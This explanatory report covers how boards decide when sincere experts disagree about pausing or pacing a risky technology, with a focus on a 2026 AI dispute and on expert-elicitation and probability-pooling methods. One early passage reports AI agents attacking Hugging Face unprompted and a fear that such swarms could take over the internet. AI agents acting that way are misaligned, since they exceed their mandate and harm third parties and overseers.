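# How boards can decide when sincere experts disagree about speeding up or pausing a dangerous technology

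## The decision a board faces when its experts split

Some technologies offer large benefits but carry a chance of catastrophe that nobody can measure well. Someone still has to decide how fast the work goes. In this report, a "board" is any body with a duty to decide or advise on whether such work proceeds, such as a company's directors, a committee advising a government, or a panel appointed by a city council. Board members rarely know the science as well as the people doing it, so they ask experts, who are sometimes well informed, honest and flatly opposed. Molecular biologists split this way in the 1970s over recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Virologists split after 2011 over experiments that make pathogens more transmissible or more deadly, and experts in artificial intelligence split in 2026.

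A board has more options than letting a technology proceed or stopping it. *Pacing* means choosing how fast a technology advances, which includes slowing it without stopping it. A *pause*, or moratorium, halts defined work for a set time or until a stated condition is met. Much of the dispute over AI is between people who want pacing and people who want a pause.

### The AI dispute of 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement with 1,386 signatures. Signers include Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that their companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Because no company or country wants to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support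 an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that pacing would need, but they did not ask for a pause.

The signers do not all have the same slowdown in mind. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote beside his signature that "we must coordinate to slow down the race." Dean Ball, another signer, said that most signers he knows mean a temporary slowdown, with progress "still much faster than even today's rate" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *The Pacing of the Frontier*).

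Amodei went further in the autumn, giving two reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). First, AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, a loop known as recursive self-improvement. Second, that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone asking them to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build AI safely. He proposed a law with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators embedded in the companies, and limits on using new models to build newer ones.

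The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, replied a day later. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) wrote that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the pause to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China seemed set on racing, the US should resume as slowly as it could without losing. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wants an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs, with exemptions for narrow systems such as the protein-folding model AlphaFold. In *DealBook AGI panel*, Constantin (2026) reports that Hendrycks once favoured narrow technical rules but gave up on them after companies blocked them for years.

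Others oppose pacing altogether, and on quite different grounds. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wants AI developed "as fast as we can", according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed* (2026). He puts the chance of an AI doomsday at 0%, as Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, reports. Mike Johnson, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said that a moratorium would cost the country its edge over China and that AI companies can regulate themselves. (That is Reuters' report, as relayed by Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.)

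The most developed argument on this side comes from the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*. They object that precautionary restrictions limit people's freedom before anyone has shown harm, and burden toolmakers instead of the people who misuse the tools. They also doubt that restrictions work, since rivals match the best models within months. They would put the effort into resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, through measures such as better software patching or screening orders for synthetic DNA. They wrote before the July letter, and about misuse and limits on releasing models, so their argument applies to the pacing of research only by extension. They also say little about a developer losing control of its own system.

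Huang also questions the motives of those who call for a slowdown. Motives deserve attention, but nearly everyone in this dispute, including Huang, has money or reputation at stake. A board that dismisses one side's advice for that reason could dismiss the other side's too, and would then have no advice left. The case where everyone is sincere is harder, and more useful to plan for.

### Four things to disagree about

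A board can do very little until it knows why its experts disagree, and ranking them by how fast they want to proceed hides the reasons. Their disagreement involves at least four separate questions.

**How large is the hazard?** Huang's estimate of zero is at one end of the range, and two other experts gave estimates closer to the middle. The podcaster Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, asked Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project how likely it is that a runaway loop of self-improvement will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil said around 20%, and Kokotajlo said more than 50%. They traced most of the gap to whether AI systems can keep making themselves much better on a fixed stock of computers. Both also thought the world needs a serious plan at either probability, so their disagreement may not change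 a board's decision.

The AI Futures Project's disagreement with Kapoor and Narayanan is wider. The project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* calls it "paradigmatic". The group expects AI to start improving itself within 2 to 10 years, and expects this to overturn any list of things AI cannot do.

This is a disagreement about facts, and the remedy is better forecasting. The board can ask each expert for a probability and the reasons behind it, check how well that expert's past probabilities matched events, and look for an early result that the camps predict differently. For instance, Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, which can be checked by the end of that year.

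Experts disagree about what a delay would achieve. Amodei believes that even an extra year or two, spent on making models safer, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks getting the risk very low will take many years. The form of the delay matters as well as its length. Lifland estimates that holding back one large training run for six weeks while other research continues would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days.

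In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) analysed when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. He assumed that people go on dying of ordinary causes until a successful launch, and that the chance of a disastrous launch falls as safety work advances. The best waiting time then depends on the starting risk and on how fast safety improves. Very fast safety progress favours a short wait because the risk soon drops, and very slow progress usually does too, because waiting reduces the risk so little. The longest waits are best when progress is somewhere in between. So an expert who says "safety research is going badly" has not yet given the board a reason to delay. The board should ask those who want more time what they would do with it: which experiments they would run, by what date, and which results would change their advice. Amodei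 dismissed calls for a pause in 2023 because he saw no good use for the extra time, as the models of the day were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers.

**What would rivals do meanwhile?** Speaker Johnson's argument depends entirely on the answer. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, reaches the opposite conclusion about China. He takes the safety case for pacing as given and argues that the real American advantage is computing power, at about nine times China's, which a slower research programme would leave intact. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, add that slower American progress would also slow China, since Chinese companies would have weaker models to imitate and fewer secrets to steal. Google published the transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. This is one of the cases cited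 in Lawfare to show that a leader's acceleration often helps competitors catch up.

Being an AI engineer does not give someone this knowledge. A board stuck here needs people who study China, export controls and verification, and it can also make its own restraint depend on what others do. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a pause by a single company that ends if nobody follows. Replying to the writer Scott Alexander, Irving adds that companies will not necessarily agree to a conditional pause more easily than to a plain one, because they would have to promise to act on ambiguous evidence, which they seldom do. On verification, Max Hodak, who runs the brain-implant company Science Corporation, told the panel that Constantin covered that enforcing a training ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state."

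**How should the board weigh harms against benefits?** Here people can agree on every probability and still part ways. Bostrom's simplest calculation shows how. Suppose people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence, if it goes well, raises this to about 1,400 years by curing disease and ageing. Launching at once, with a probability *x* of killing everyone, lengthens the average life if

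(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the same arithmetic would put the limit at one third. On either version a 10% chance of annihilation is worth taking, while Bostrom's opponents regard 10% as wildly irresponsible. The calculation counts only the interests of people who already exist. Anyone who also counts future generations will get a very different limit, and in the preface to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* Bostrom says that important factors lie outside his analysis. Nor does he simply favour speed. For many settings of his model the best plan is to move fast towards the capability and pause briefly before full use. The mathematician Olle Häggström nonetheless reads the paper as mostly a case for rushing, a position that he calls "abhorrent" in *Full speed ahead*.

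No forecast will settle a disagreement about how to weigh the stakes. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) holds that the stakes of regulating AI too much are minuscule compared with those of regulating it too little, which is partly a judgement about what matters. The remedy is to state the weights openly and let people with the standing to choose them do so, whether they are elected officials, citizens or, for some purposes, shareholders.

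Sorting the dispute this way changes what a board would do next. Amodei and Lifland both think the danger is serious, but they disagree about how long safety work will take, and therefore about whether China has to be part of any solution. Asking them for more careful estimates of the chance of catastrophe would do little to resolve that disagreement.

### What a board can choose

A board has roughly four options: let the work proceed, let it proceed with conditions, delay it, or stop it. The conditions can vary widely. Lifland and colleagues, for example, suggest requiring companies to spend perhaps 70% of their computing power on serving customers and 25% on safety work that they publish, which leaves little for making models more capable. They also describe a legal limit on risk, such as keeping the chance of existential catastrophe below 1% a month, enforced by outside assessors.

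Which of these a board can really choose depends on what kind of board it is.

| Kind of board | Power over the work | Whom the choice binds |
|---|---|---|
| Company directors | Decide | Their own company |
| A trust that oversees a company | Usually indirect, by appointing or removing directors | That company |
| A regulator or minister with legal powers | Decide | Everyone in the jurisdiction |
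| A government advisory board | Advise | Nobody, until an official acts |
| A city review panel | Advise the council | Local laboratories, once the council acts |

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on research open to misuse, belongs in the fourth row. The embedded evaluators that Amodei wants would have even less power, since their job is to check and report. An advisory board can submit two opposed opinions and explain the split, but directors have to decide whether the training run starts on Monday. They cannot order the international slowdown that Lifland wants, though they can pause their own work and see whether others follow.

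Boards under pressure often adopt one of two rules that seem to spare them the choice. The first is to follow the experts. When experts split, a board can follow only some of them, so whoever decides which experts to invite has made the decision. Counting the experts on each side does little to help. The 1,386 people who signed the July letter chose to sign, so a board can't tell from their number what share of their colleagues agree. The rule also lets experts decide how to weigh harms against benefits, and their training gives them no special authority to do that.

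The other rule is to wait for consensus. Waiting lets the work continue if it is under way and extends the pause indefinitely if it is on hold, so the last holdout can veto any change. Consensus may also come too late to be useful. An actual attack by AI agents was part of what changed Amodei's position between 2023 and 2026, and a board would rather decide before one happens. In Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement*, writers from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, suggest the more honest approach of admitting that the risk is uncertain and taking steps now that would sacrifice little if it turned out to be overblown. The board would still be making a decision, but openly, so people could challenge it.

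### A numerical example

Suppose a board must choose between letting a project proceed now and delaying it by one year. Its experts form two camps. Camp A puts the chance that proceeding now leads to catastrophe at 0.1%, and camp B puts it at 10%. Both accept that a year's delay would halve the chance, to 0.05% for camp A and 5% for camp B. The total loss from waiting, including the loss from benefits arriving a year late, is 1 unit. The loss from a catastrophe is 50 units.

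These numbers are all invented and do not describe AI or any virus. The example is also simpler than a real dispute, because the camps disagree only about the size of the hazard. They agree on what a delay would do and how bad each outcome would be, and no rival is racing to develop the technology. A real board could be unsure about all of these things at once.

The 50 is the number most open to dispute. It means that a catastrophe is fifty times as bad as a year's delay, which might be right for an accident that a society survives but is far too low for human extinction. Some people would refuse to give any figure because they think certain losses can't be weighed against a delay. But if a catastrophe is infinitely bad, any reduction in its probability outweighs any finite harm from waiting. The board must then delay whether camp A or camp B is right, and delay again each year for as long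 as waiting lowers the risk at all. A ceiling on risk, like the 1% a month that Lifland and colleagues mention, avoids the need for such a figure, but someone still has to justify setting it at 1% rather than 0.1%.

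## Pool the experts' probabilities and act on the expected result

A board with a split panel can ask each expert for a probability, combine the answers into one number, and choose the option with the lowest expected loss. Supporters of this method point out that boards rely on probabilities anyway. Directors who let a training run start have judged the chance of disaster to be small enough, even if nobody named a figure. Nobody can later check an unstated figure or find out whose it was. The US government sought explicit numbers when it commissioned a risk assessment of gain-of-function research.

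Words are a poor substitute for numbers because experts can use the same word for very different probabilities. *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, by M. Granger Morgan, describes an exercise in which the leaders of the US Environmental Protection Agency's Science Advisory Board put numbers on words proposed for the agency's cancer guidelines. The lowest probability that members attached to "likely" varied by a factor of 10,000, and the range for "likely" overlapped with the range for "not likely". So two experts who both call an accident "unlikely" could be further apart than camps A and B in the numerical example, which differ by a factor of 100.

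The risk consultant Willy Aspinall made the case for pooling in a *Nature* article, excerpted in Resources' *The Cooke Method* (2010). In the mid-1990s, a volcano threatened to erupt on the Caribbean island of Montserrat, and the authorities needed advice on warnings, travel restrictions and evacuations. Using a method devised by Roger Cooke, a researcher at Resources for the Future, a group of volcanologists gave them useful guidance within two hours, including the percentage chance of a violent explosion. Aspinall objects that ordinary committees give every member one vote, as if all were equally informed and impartial. Pressing members to agree makes matters worse, because outsiders then mistake consensus for certainty. Aspinall wrote that the goal "should be to quantify uncertainty, not to remove it."

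Under Cooke's method, experts agree beforehand on how to combine their answers and then accept the result, even if they still disagree about the science. Cooke and Goossens set four conditions for such a method: reviewers must be able to reproduce the result from the data, someone must test the experts' answers against facts, the scoring must reward experts for saying what they believe, and nobody may mark an expert down before seeing how that expert performs. These conditions would appeal to a board with two hostile camps, since both would have accepted the rule before knowing which of them it favoured.

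Supporters of the method accept that it has limits. Morgan warns that elicitation is not a cheap substitute for research, and that people can know a great deal about a subject without being able to predict it, particularly when the outcome depends on how people behave. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) gives the toxicity of a new substance to humans as an example of an ideal question, one that researchers could answer by measurement in theory but not in practice. The chance that a virus escapes from a given type of laboratory is fairly close to that ideal, but the chance that a rival company would use a pause to catch up is far from it.

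### Running an elicitation

*Structured expert elicitation* is a formal procedure for collecting experts' probabilities and their reasons, then combining the probabilities. It needs an analyst to design it and a facilitator to run the meetings, preferably both neutral about the outcome. It also needs at least one specialist to help write the questions, who therefore can't answer them.

**Choosing the experts.** *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* (Hanea, Hemming and Nane, 2021) gives the usual advice as four to ten people. With fewer than five, one outlier can move the result a lot, and beyond about twelve, each new person adds little. Credentials and colleagues' recommendations don't predict who judges uncertain facts well, so organisers should look for variety instead. Morgan adds that the panel should include every major school of thought, whatever share of the field each one has,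 because it is not an opinion poll.

That advice causes trouble if the analyst simply averages the experts' probabilities. Suppose a panel of twelve has eight members from camp B, who say 10%, and four from camp A, who say 0.1%. The average is 6.7%. With four members from camp B and eight from camp A, it is 3.4%. A board using the example's figures would delay in one case and proceed in the other, as shown later. If the organisers picked people to cover the range of views, the number of experts in each camp carries no information, so the analyst should assign weights to the camps rather than to individual experts.

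A good question for the experts has an answer that events could settle, at least in principle. For example, the organisers could ask "In the next ten years, how many people outside the laboratory will catch an infection that started there?" rather than "Is this research dangerous?" They try the questions out on a specialist first, because experts who read a question differently will appear to disagree about the facts. Hanea and colleagues report that about 20 questions a day is reasonable.

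The order of the questions also matters. People tend to stick close to the first number they think of, so Morgan asks for the extremes first and the best estimate last. In Morgan's example, a colleague says the drive to the airport could take at most 45 minutes. When asked if it has ever taken longer, the colleague remembers missing a flight after an hour's drive, and raises the maximum to 65 minutes. Morgan also likes to bring along a junior researcher who has just reviewed the literature and can point out when an answer conflicts with published work. Some experts have forgotten the work, but more often they know it and distrust it, and the board learns why.

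**Estimating, explaining and revising.** All the main methods have experts write down their first estimates privately, with reasons, so that a dominant colleague can't sway them. Some then let the experts see each other's figures, discuss the evidence and estimate again. Discussion shows when someone has misread a question and brings out evidence that only one person had. But it also makes the estimates less independent, so five similar answers may give little more information than one. In the data that Hanea and colleagues describe, experts mostly stayed near their first figure and moved only when they heard a good reason.

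Either the experts agree on a joint probability through discussion, or the analyst applies a *pooling rule*, a formula that combines several probabilities into one.

None of this has to take months. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), whose scientists routinely have to put numbers on uncertain hazards, publishes full and streamlined versions of the procedure and says its methods can fit any time limit, including an emergency. It also argues, in reply to critics, that being subjective doesn't make the exercise unscientific, because somebody has to judge what the data mean even when the data are good.

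### Delphi, IDEA, Sheffield and SSHAC

Delphi is the best-known method for getting experts to revise their estimates. They give estimates and reasons, see everyone else's, and revise over several rounds in the hope that they will converge. If they don't, the analyst can average their final estimates.

*Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* (Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, 2020) describes the IDEA method, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert studies the problem, makes a private estimate, discusses the group's estimates, and then makes a second private estimate. The analyst combines the second set, usually with equal weights. For each quantity, experts typically give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate, then say how confident they are that the true value lies within that range. This reduces overconfidence compared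 with asking for fixed percentiles.

The Sheffield method, known as SHELF, also begins with private estimates and a discussion. But the group then has to settle on one probability distribution, and the record contains no second set of individual estimates.

The US nuclear regulator's process aims instead to capture the whole field's state of knowledge, not just the views of the experts who take part. In 1997, after four years of work, the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) released its advice on using multiple experts to assess earthquake hazards. The US Geological Survey's *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs* (2009) recounts this history, and the regulator's current version of the advice is *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies*. In a SSHAC study, some experts act as proponents and defend a particular model. Others act as evaluators,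 who must weigh every credible model, including ones they dislike. The evaluators then build a distribution meant to cover the centre and full range of informed technical opinion, while a separate panel reviews the work from the start.

| Method | Contact between experts | Individual second estimate | What produces the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Estimates and reasons circulate between rounds | Yes, often several | Convergence, or an average if that fails |
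| IDEA | Discussion of the first estimates | Yes, in private | A formula, usually with equal weights |
| Sheffield (SHELF) | Facilitated discussion | No | Agreement on one distribution |
| SSHAC | Workshops where proponents defend their models | Evaluators revise as they go | Evaluators' judgement of the range of informed opinion |
| Cooke's classical model | Only enough to clear up ambiguities | No | A formula, with weights from test scores |

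For a board whose experts sharply disagree, IDEA looks more useful than Sheffield. The board can compare the experts' private estimates from before and after discussion to see how much of the disagreement came from misunderstanding and how much remained. Sheffield's agreed distribution can hide this. SSHAC preserves the disagreement best, because both 0.1% and 10% would appear in the final distribution. But the evaluators must decide how much weight each gets, and those weights affect the expected loss calculated from the distribution. Hanea and colleagues know of no large experiment comparing the main protocols, so a board should not expect proof that one of them is the most accurate.

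### Cooke's classical model

Cooke proposes weighting the experts by testing them. Along with the board's own questions, experts answer *calibration questions* from their field, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, give the example of asking in November about vaccination rates that an official report will publish in December. Testing seems worthwhile, since fewer than a third of the experts in 33 applications that Colson and Cooke reviewed were statistically accurate.

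For every quantity, the expert states three values, called the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. She thinks that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below the first, an even chance of falling below the second, and a 95% chance of falling below the third. These values create four bins. If she judges her own uncertainty well, the true answers should land in the bins, over many questions, in the proportions

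*p* = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. To measure it, the analyst counts the share of true answers that actually landed in each bin, *s*, and works out how far *s* is from *p*. With *M* questions the measure is

*T* = 2*M* × Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ),

where the sum runs over the four bins. *T* is zero for a perfect match and grows as the match gets worse. For an expert whose quantiles are right, and with enough independent questions, *T* follows a standard curve, the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that such an expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. Statisticians call this a p-value. A score near 1 is good, and a score near 0 means that luck is a poor excuse.

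Suppose an expert answers ten calibration questions. Two true values fall below her 90% range, three fall in each of the middle bins, and two fall above the range. So *s* = (0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2), and

*T* = 20 × [0.4 × ln(0.2 / 0.05) + 0.6 × ln(0.3 / 0.45)] ≈ 20 × 0.311 ≈ 6.22.

Her calibration score is about 0.10. Analysts often treat anything above 0.05 as acceptable, so she passes, even though the truth fell outside her "90%" ranges four times out of ten. If she had answered twenty questions with the same proportions, *T* would double and her score would drop to about 0.006. Ten questions are too few to tell whether an expert judges uncertainty poorly or was unlucky.

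The same ten answers look worse on a simpler check. Colson and Cooke calculate that an expert whose 90% ranges were accurate would have only a 0.01 probability of missing four or more times out of ten. That check ignores where the answers fall within the range. Cooke's formula uses all four bins, but it relies on an approximation that Hanea and Nane show is rough with ten questions. They also describe two imaginary experts who gave identical ranges for ten quantities. One scored 0.83, the highest score possible with ten questions. The other scored 0.39, only because four of that expert's middle estimates were exactly right, which moved those answers into a neighbouring bin. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, agrees that ten questions reveal only large differences, but defends the number as a compromise that saves the experts' time. Hanea and Nane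 prefer at least fifteen.

Calibration alone would reward experts for giving uselessly wide ranges. The second score, for information, measures how much the expert has narrowed things down compared with spreading the probability evenly over the whole range of plausible values. For one question it is

*I* = Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ / *g*ᵢ),

where *g*ᵢ is the fraction of the whole range that bin *i* takes up. For a percentage between 0 and 100, an expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores about 1.14, and one who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55. The analyst averages this over the questions.

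An expert's weight is then proportional to

calibration score × information score,

provided that the calibration score reaches a chosen cut-off. Below the cut-off the weight is zero. The cut-off has a technical purpose: with it, experts can maximise their long-run score only by stating what they really believe. Calibration dominates the product, because it can vary between experts by factors of thousands while information seldom varies by more than three. Narrow ranges therefore can't rescue an expert who is usually wrong.

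Suppose the expert with the calibration score of 0.10 has an information score of 1.14, and a colleague has a calibration score of 0.39 and an information score of 0.55. Multiplying each expert's two scores gives 0.114 and 0.215, so she gets about 35% of the weight and the colleague gets 65%. Hanea and Nane advise against reading much into differences between calibration scores that are both above 0.05. But the formula uses the scores without adjustment, so a difference that could easily be luck gives the colleague nearly twice her weight.

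The cut-off can have a more drastic effect. Analysts often choose the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score, and Cooke reports that this typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight. Cooke argues that those experts already capture what the others know, and that everyone's reasons stay on the record. This is plausible when the experts broadly share a view of the subject. When there are two camps, the cut-off could remove one of them from the calculation entirely, and that camp would be unlikely to accept that the remaining experts had captured its view. A board with two camps would do better to fix a low cut-off in advance, which Cooke's method permits, so that every expert keeps some weight.

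The classical model also fits a board's needs poorly, because it was built for quantities such as tonnes, deaths or percentages, and a board usually wants the probability of a single event. Cooke proposed a version for such probabilities, but it needs many more calibration questions and few people have used it. Hanea and colleagues suggest rephrasing the question as a frequency where possible, such as "out of 1,000 laboratories like this one, how many would have a serious leak in a year?" That works for laboratory leaks, but it is much harder to imagine 1,000 separate launches of the first superintelligence. For an event like that, Hanea and colleagues would use only each expert's best estimate.

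### Two averages and two decisions

Whatever weights the experts are given, someone still has to choose a formula for combining their probabilities. Hemming and colleagues observe that "equal weights" could mean the ordinary average, the median or several other kinds of mean, and that analysts rarely test their choice. In the numerical example, the project goes ahead under some formulas but not others.

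In that example a catastrophe is a loss of 50 units, while a year's delay is a loss of 1 unit and halves the risk. If *p* is the chance of catastrophe when the board proceeds now, the expected loss is 50*p* from proceeding and 1 + 25*p* from delaying. These are equal when 25*p* = 1, or *p* = 4%. The board should delay if *p* is higher than that and proceed if it is lower.

The ordinary average of the two camps is (0.1% + 10%) / 2 = 5.05%, which favours delay.

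The other main candidate takes the geometric mean of the camps' odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so camp A's odds are 0.001 / 0.999 ≈ 0.0010 and camp B's are 0.1 / 0.9 ≈ 0.1111. Their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is about 0.0105. Converting back to a probability gives 0.0105 / 1.0105, or about 1.04%, which favours proceeding.

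| Probability used | Chance if the board proceeds | Expected loss, proceed | Expected loss, delay | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camp A alone | 0.1% | 0.05 | 1.03 | Proceed |
| Camp B alone | 10% | 5.00 | 3.50 | Delay |
| Ordinary average | 5.05% | 2.53 | 2.26 | Delay |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.04% | 0.52 | 1.26 | Proceed |

The ordinary average is easiest to justify if the board believes that one camp is right but has no idea which. It then faces a 50% chance of a 0.1% risk and a 50% chance of a 10% risk, which is a 5.05% risk overall. The average also exactly preserves the camps' shared view that waiting a year halves the risk. Pooling the odds separately for each option gives a risk of 1.04% now and 0.51% after a delay, which is slightly less than half. Cooke's model uses a weighted version of the ordinary average.

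The weakness of averaging is that the highest estimate dominates. If camp A cut its figure from 0.1% to one in a billion, the average would barely move, from 5.05% to 5.00%. With two equally weighted camps, either can force a delay by claiming a risk above 8%, even if the other claims zero.

Supporters of the geometric mean think that a hundredfold or a millionfold difference should affect the pooled probability. Their rule makes sense if both camps are reading the same evidence with some error, and an expert is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. It also gives the same answer whether the analyst updates on new evidence before or after pooling. Suppose a test gives a result that everyone agrees is five times as likely if catastrophe is coming. The geometric mean gives about 5% in either order, while the ordinary average gives 18% if the analyst updates each camp's probability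 first and 21% if the analyst pools first.

Defenders of the average can reasonably reply that camp B thought the worrying result more likely than camp A did, so seeing that result should raise the board's confidence in camp B. Pooling first and updating afterwards does this, and 21% is the right answer for a board that began with equal confidence in the two camps. The lower figure comes from leaving the weights at 50–50 after the evidence has favoured camp B.

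The geometric mean also has a weakness, because a single estimate of zero makes the pooled probability zero, whatever the other experts say. Jensen Huang, for example, puts the chance of an AI doomsday at zero. Analysts can replace zeros with a small number, but then the result depends on how small a number they choose.

When camps hold rival theories of how the danger works, it seems more accurate to assume that one of them is right than that both are estimating the same quantity with some error. That favours the ordinary average here, but it doesn't determine the weights. With the ordinary average, the board should delay if it gives camp B more than about 39% of the weight; with the geometric mean, the threshold is about 79%. Suppose camp B's estimate came from the expert with 35% of the weight in the earlier illustration, and camp A's from the colleague with 65%. The ordinary average would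 then be 3.5%, and the board would proceed, whereas equal weights would have led it to delay. The decision would have been reversed by ten calibration questions on which both experts had acceptable scores.

Morgan favours explicit probabilities but thinks it generally better not to combine them, because when experts hold very different models of the science, the combined distribution may represent nobody's judgement. *Our Knowledge of the World is Often Not Simple* (Morgan, 2015) rejects the argument that policymaking needs a single representation of an uncertain quantity. A board that followed this advice would see 0.1% and 10% side by side, with the reasons for each. It would still have to choose, but on the example's figures it could ask whether it is at least 39% confident in camp B, which is a more manageable question than how likely catastrophe is. Directors can argue openly about their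 confidence in camp B, knowing that a small change in it could change the answer.

### Agreement for incompatible reasons

So far the experts have disagreed only about facts. Pooling has a more serious problem when their values also differ, and a board may not notice the problem if all the experts recommend the same thing.

Suppose two advisers agree that a year's delay would mean a loss of 1 unit and halve the risk of catastrophe. The first puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and the loss from it at 1,000 units. The second puts the chance at 10% and the loss at 10 units. Each calculates an expected loss of 1 unit from proceeding and 1.5 from delaying, so both recommend proceeding. If the board averages their probabilities and, separately, their estimates of the loss, it gets a 5.05% chance of losing 505 units. Proceeding then has an expected loss of about 25.5 units and delaying about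 13.8, so the board delays even though both advisers recommended proceeding.

Using the geometric mean would have avoided this reversal, but no formula avoids them all. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, considered groups that form their probabilities only from members' probabilities and their values only from members' values. They required the group to adopt any probability on which all members agree, and never to choose an option that every member thinks is worse than another. They proved that a group can meet both requirements only if it always adopts the same member's probabilities.

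Philippe Mongin's *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2016) questions whether a group should always respect a unanimous preference, because agreement carries much less authority when people reach it for conflicting reasons. The two advisers agree only because each rejects something the other believes. If the first accepted the second's probability, she would face a 10% chance of losing 1,000 units and would insist on delay. The second would also want delay after accepting the first's view of how bad a catastrophe is. A board that asked them only for a recommendation would hear two votes for proceeding and would not learn that their reasons conflict.

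People who run elicitations usually reply that a board should take only facts from its experts and supply the values itself. Hanea and colleagues recommend keeping the two separate as far as possible. The theorem then no longer applies, because the board isn't combining the experts' values. If it has set the harm from a catastrophe at 50 units, it ignores the advisers' figures of 1,000 and 10, averages their probabilities to 5.05%, and delays. It must then be willing to overrule a unanimous panel and explain why.

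The reply works well for a minister or an elected council, who have some standing to choose the values. It works less well for a company's directors, who may disagree about values as sharply as the advisers do. If they do, the board faces the original problem among its own members, and a pooled probability can't resolve it.

Facts and values are also hard to separate in practice. Hanea and colleagues concede that scientific judgement is value-laden. An expert who fears a catastrophe may overstate its probability so that the board takes it seriously, and one who fears losing cures may understate that probability. Cooke's scoring discourages this on the calibration questions, whose answers become known, but no one will score an expert's estimate of a catastrophe that the board prevents.

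Experts who share the same values can also agree on a probability for incompatible reasons. Suppose two virologists both put the risk of a project at 5%, one because of accidental leaks and the other because of theft. Their average is also 5%, which hides the disagreement. If the board delays the project for a year to install better air filters, the first will expect a large improvement and the second almost none. A board that recorded only the average would not know that half its panel thought the delay was a waste of time.

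## Have the camps argue before a neutral panel

The two virologists who both say 5% will seem to agree until someone makes them challenge each other's reasoning. A board can do this by having each camp make its case, try to refute the other's, and answer questions before a panel with no stake in the result.

Supporters think a board learns more from hearing the camps argue than from reading a consensus report. People writing a consensus report tend to cut whatever they can't agree on so that everyone can sign, and that is the part a divided board most needs. In an argument, each camp has the motive and the knowledge to find the weak steps in the other's case. Board members can also judge some things without knowing the science, such as whether a camp answered an objection or changed the subject.

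Nobody has to state a probability, so the approach also suits experts who distrust numbers. But it gives the organisers a lot of power, because they choose the question, the advocates and the judges.

### Five ways to organise the argument

A *red team* attacks a plan or claim and a *blue team* defends it. Usually the organisation that owns the plan sets the question and gives the red team access to its material. The red team lists the ways the plan could fail, the blue team answers each one, and the owner decides what to change. Armed forces use red teams to think like the enemy or to challenge a decision while it can still be changed. In August 2021 a US drone strike in Afghanistan, aimed at a supposed suicide bomber, killed ten civilians. *A Quantum-like Model of Interdependence for Embodied Human–Machine Teams* reports that the Defense Department's review concluded a red team might have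 prevented the strike. AI companies also use red teams, sometimes made up of outside evaluators.

In *devil's advocacy*, one member of a group criticises the favoured plan, whether or not she believes the criticism, and doesn't have to propose an alternative. The group revises the plan, and she criticises the new version.

*Dialectical inquiry* is more demanding. Half the group writes a plan and lists the assumptions behind it. The other half builds a rival plan on the opposite assumptions. The two halves then debate until they agree on which assumptions to keep, and write a final plan based on those. If a board were considering a pause in AI training, the first plan might assume that Chinese companies would catch up during it, and the second that they would slow down too.

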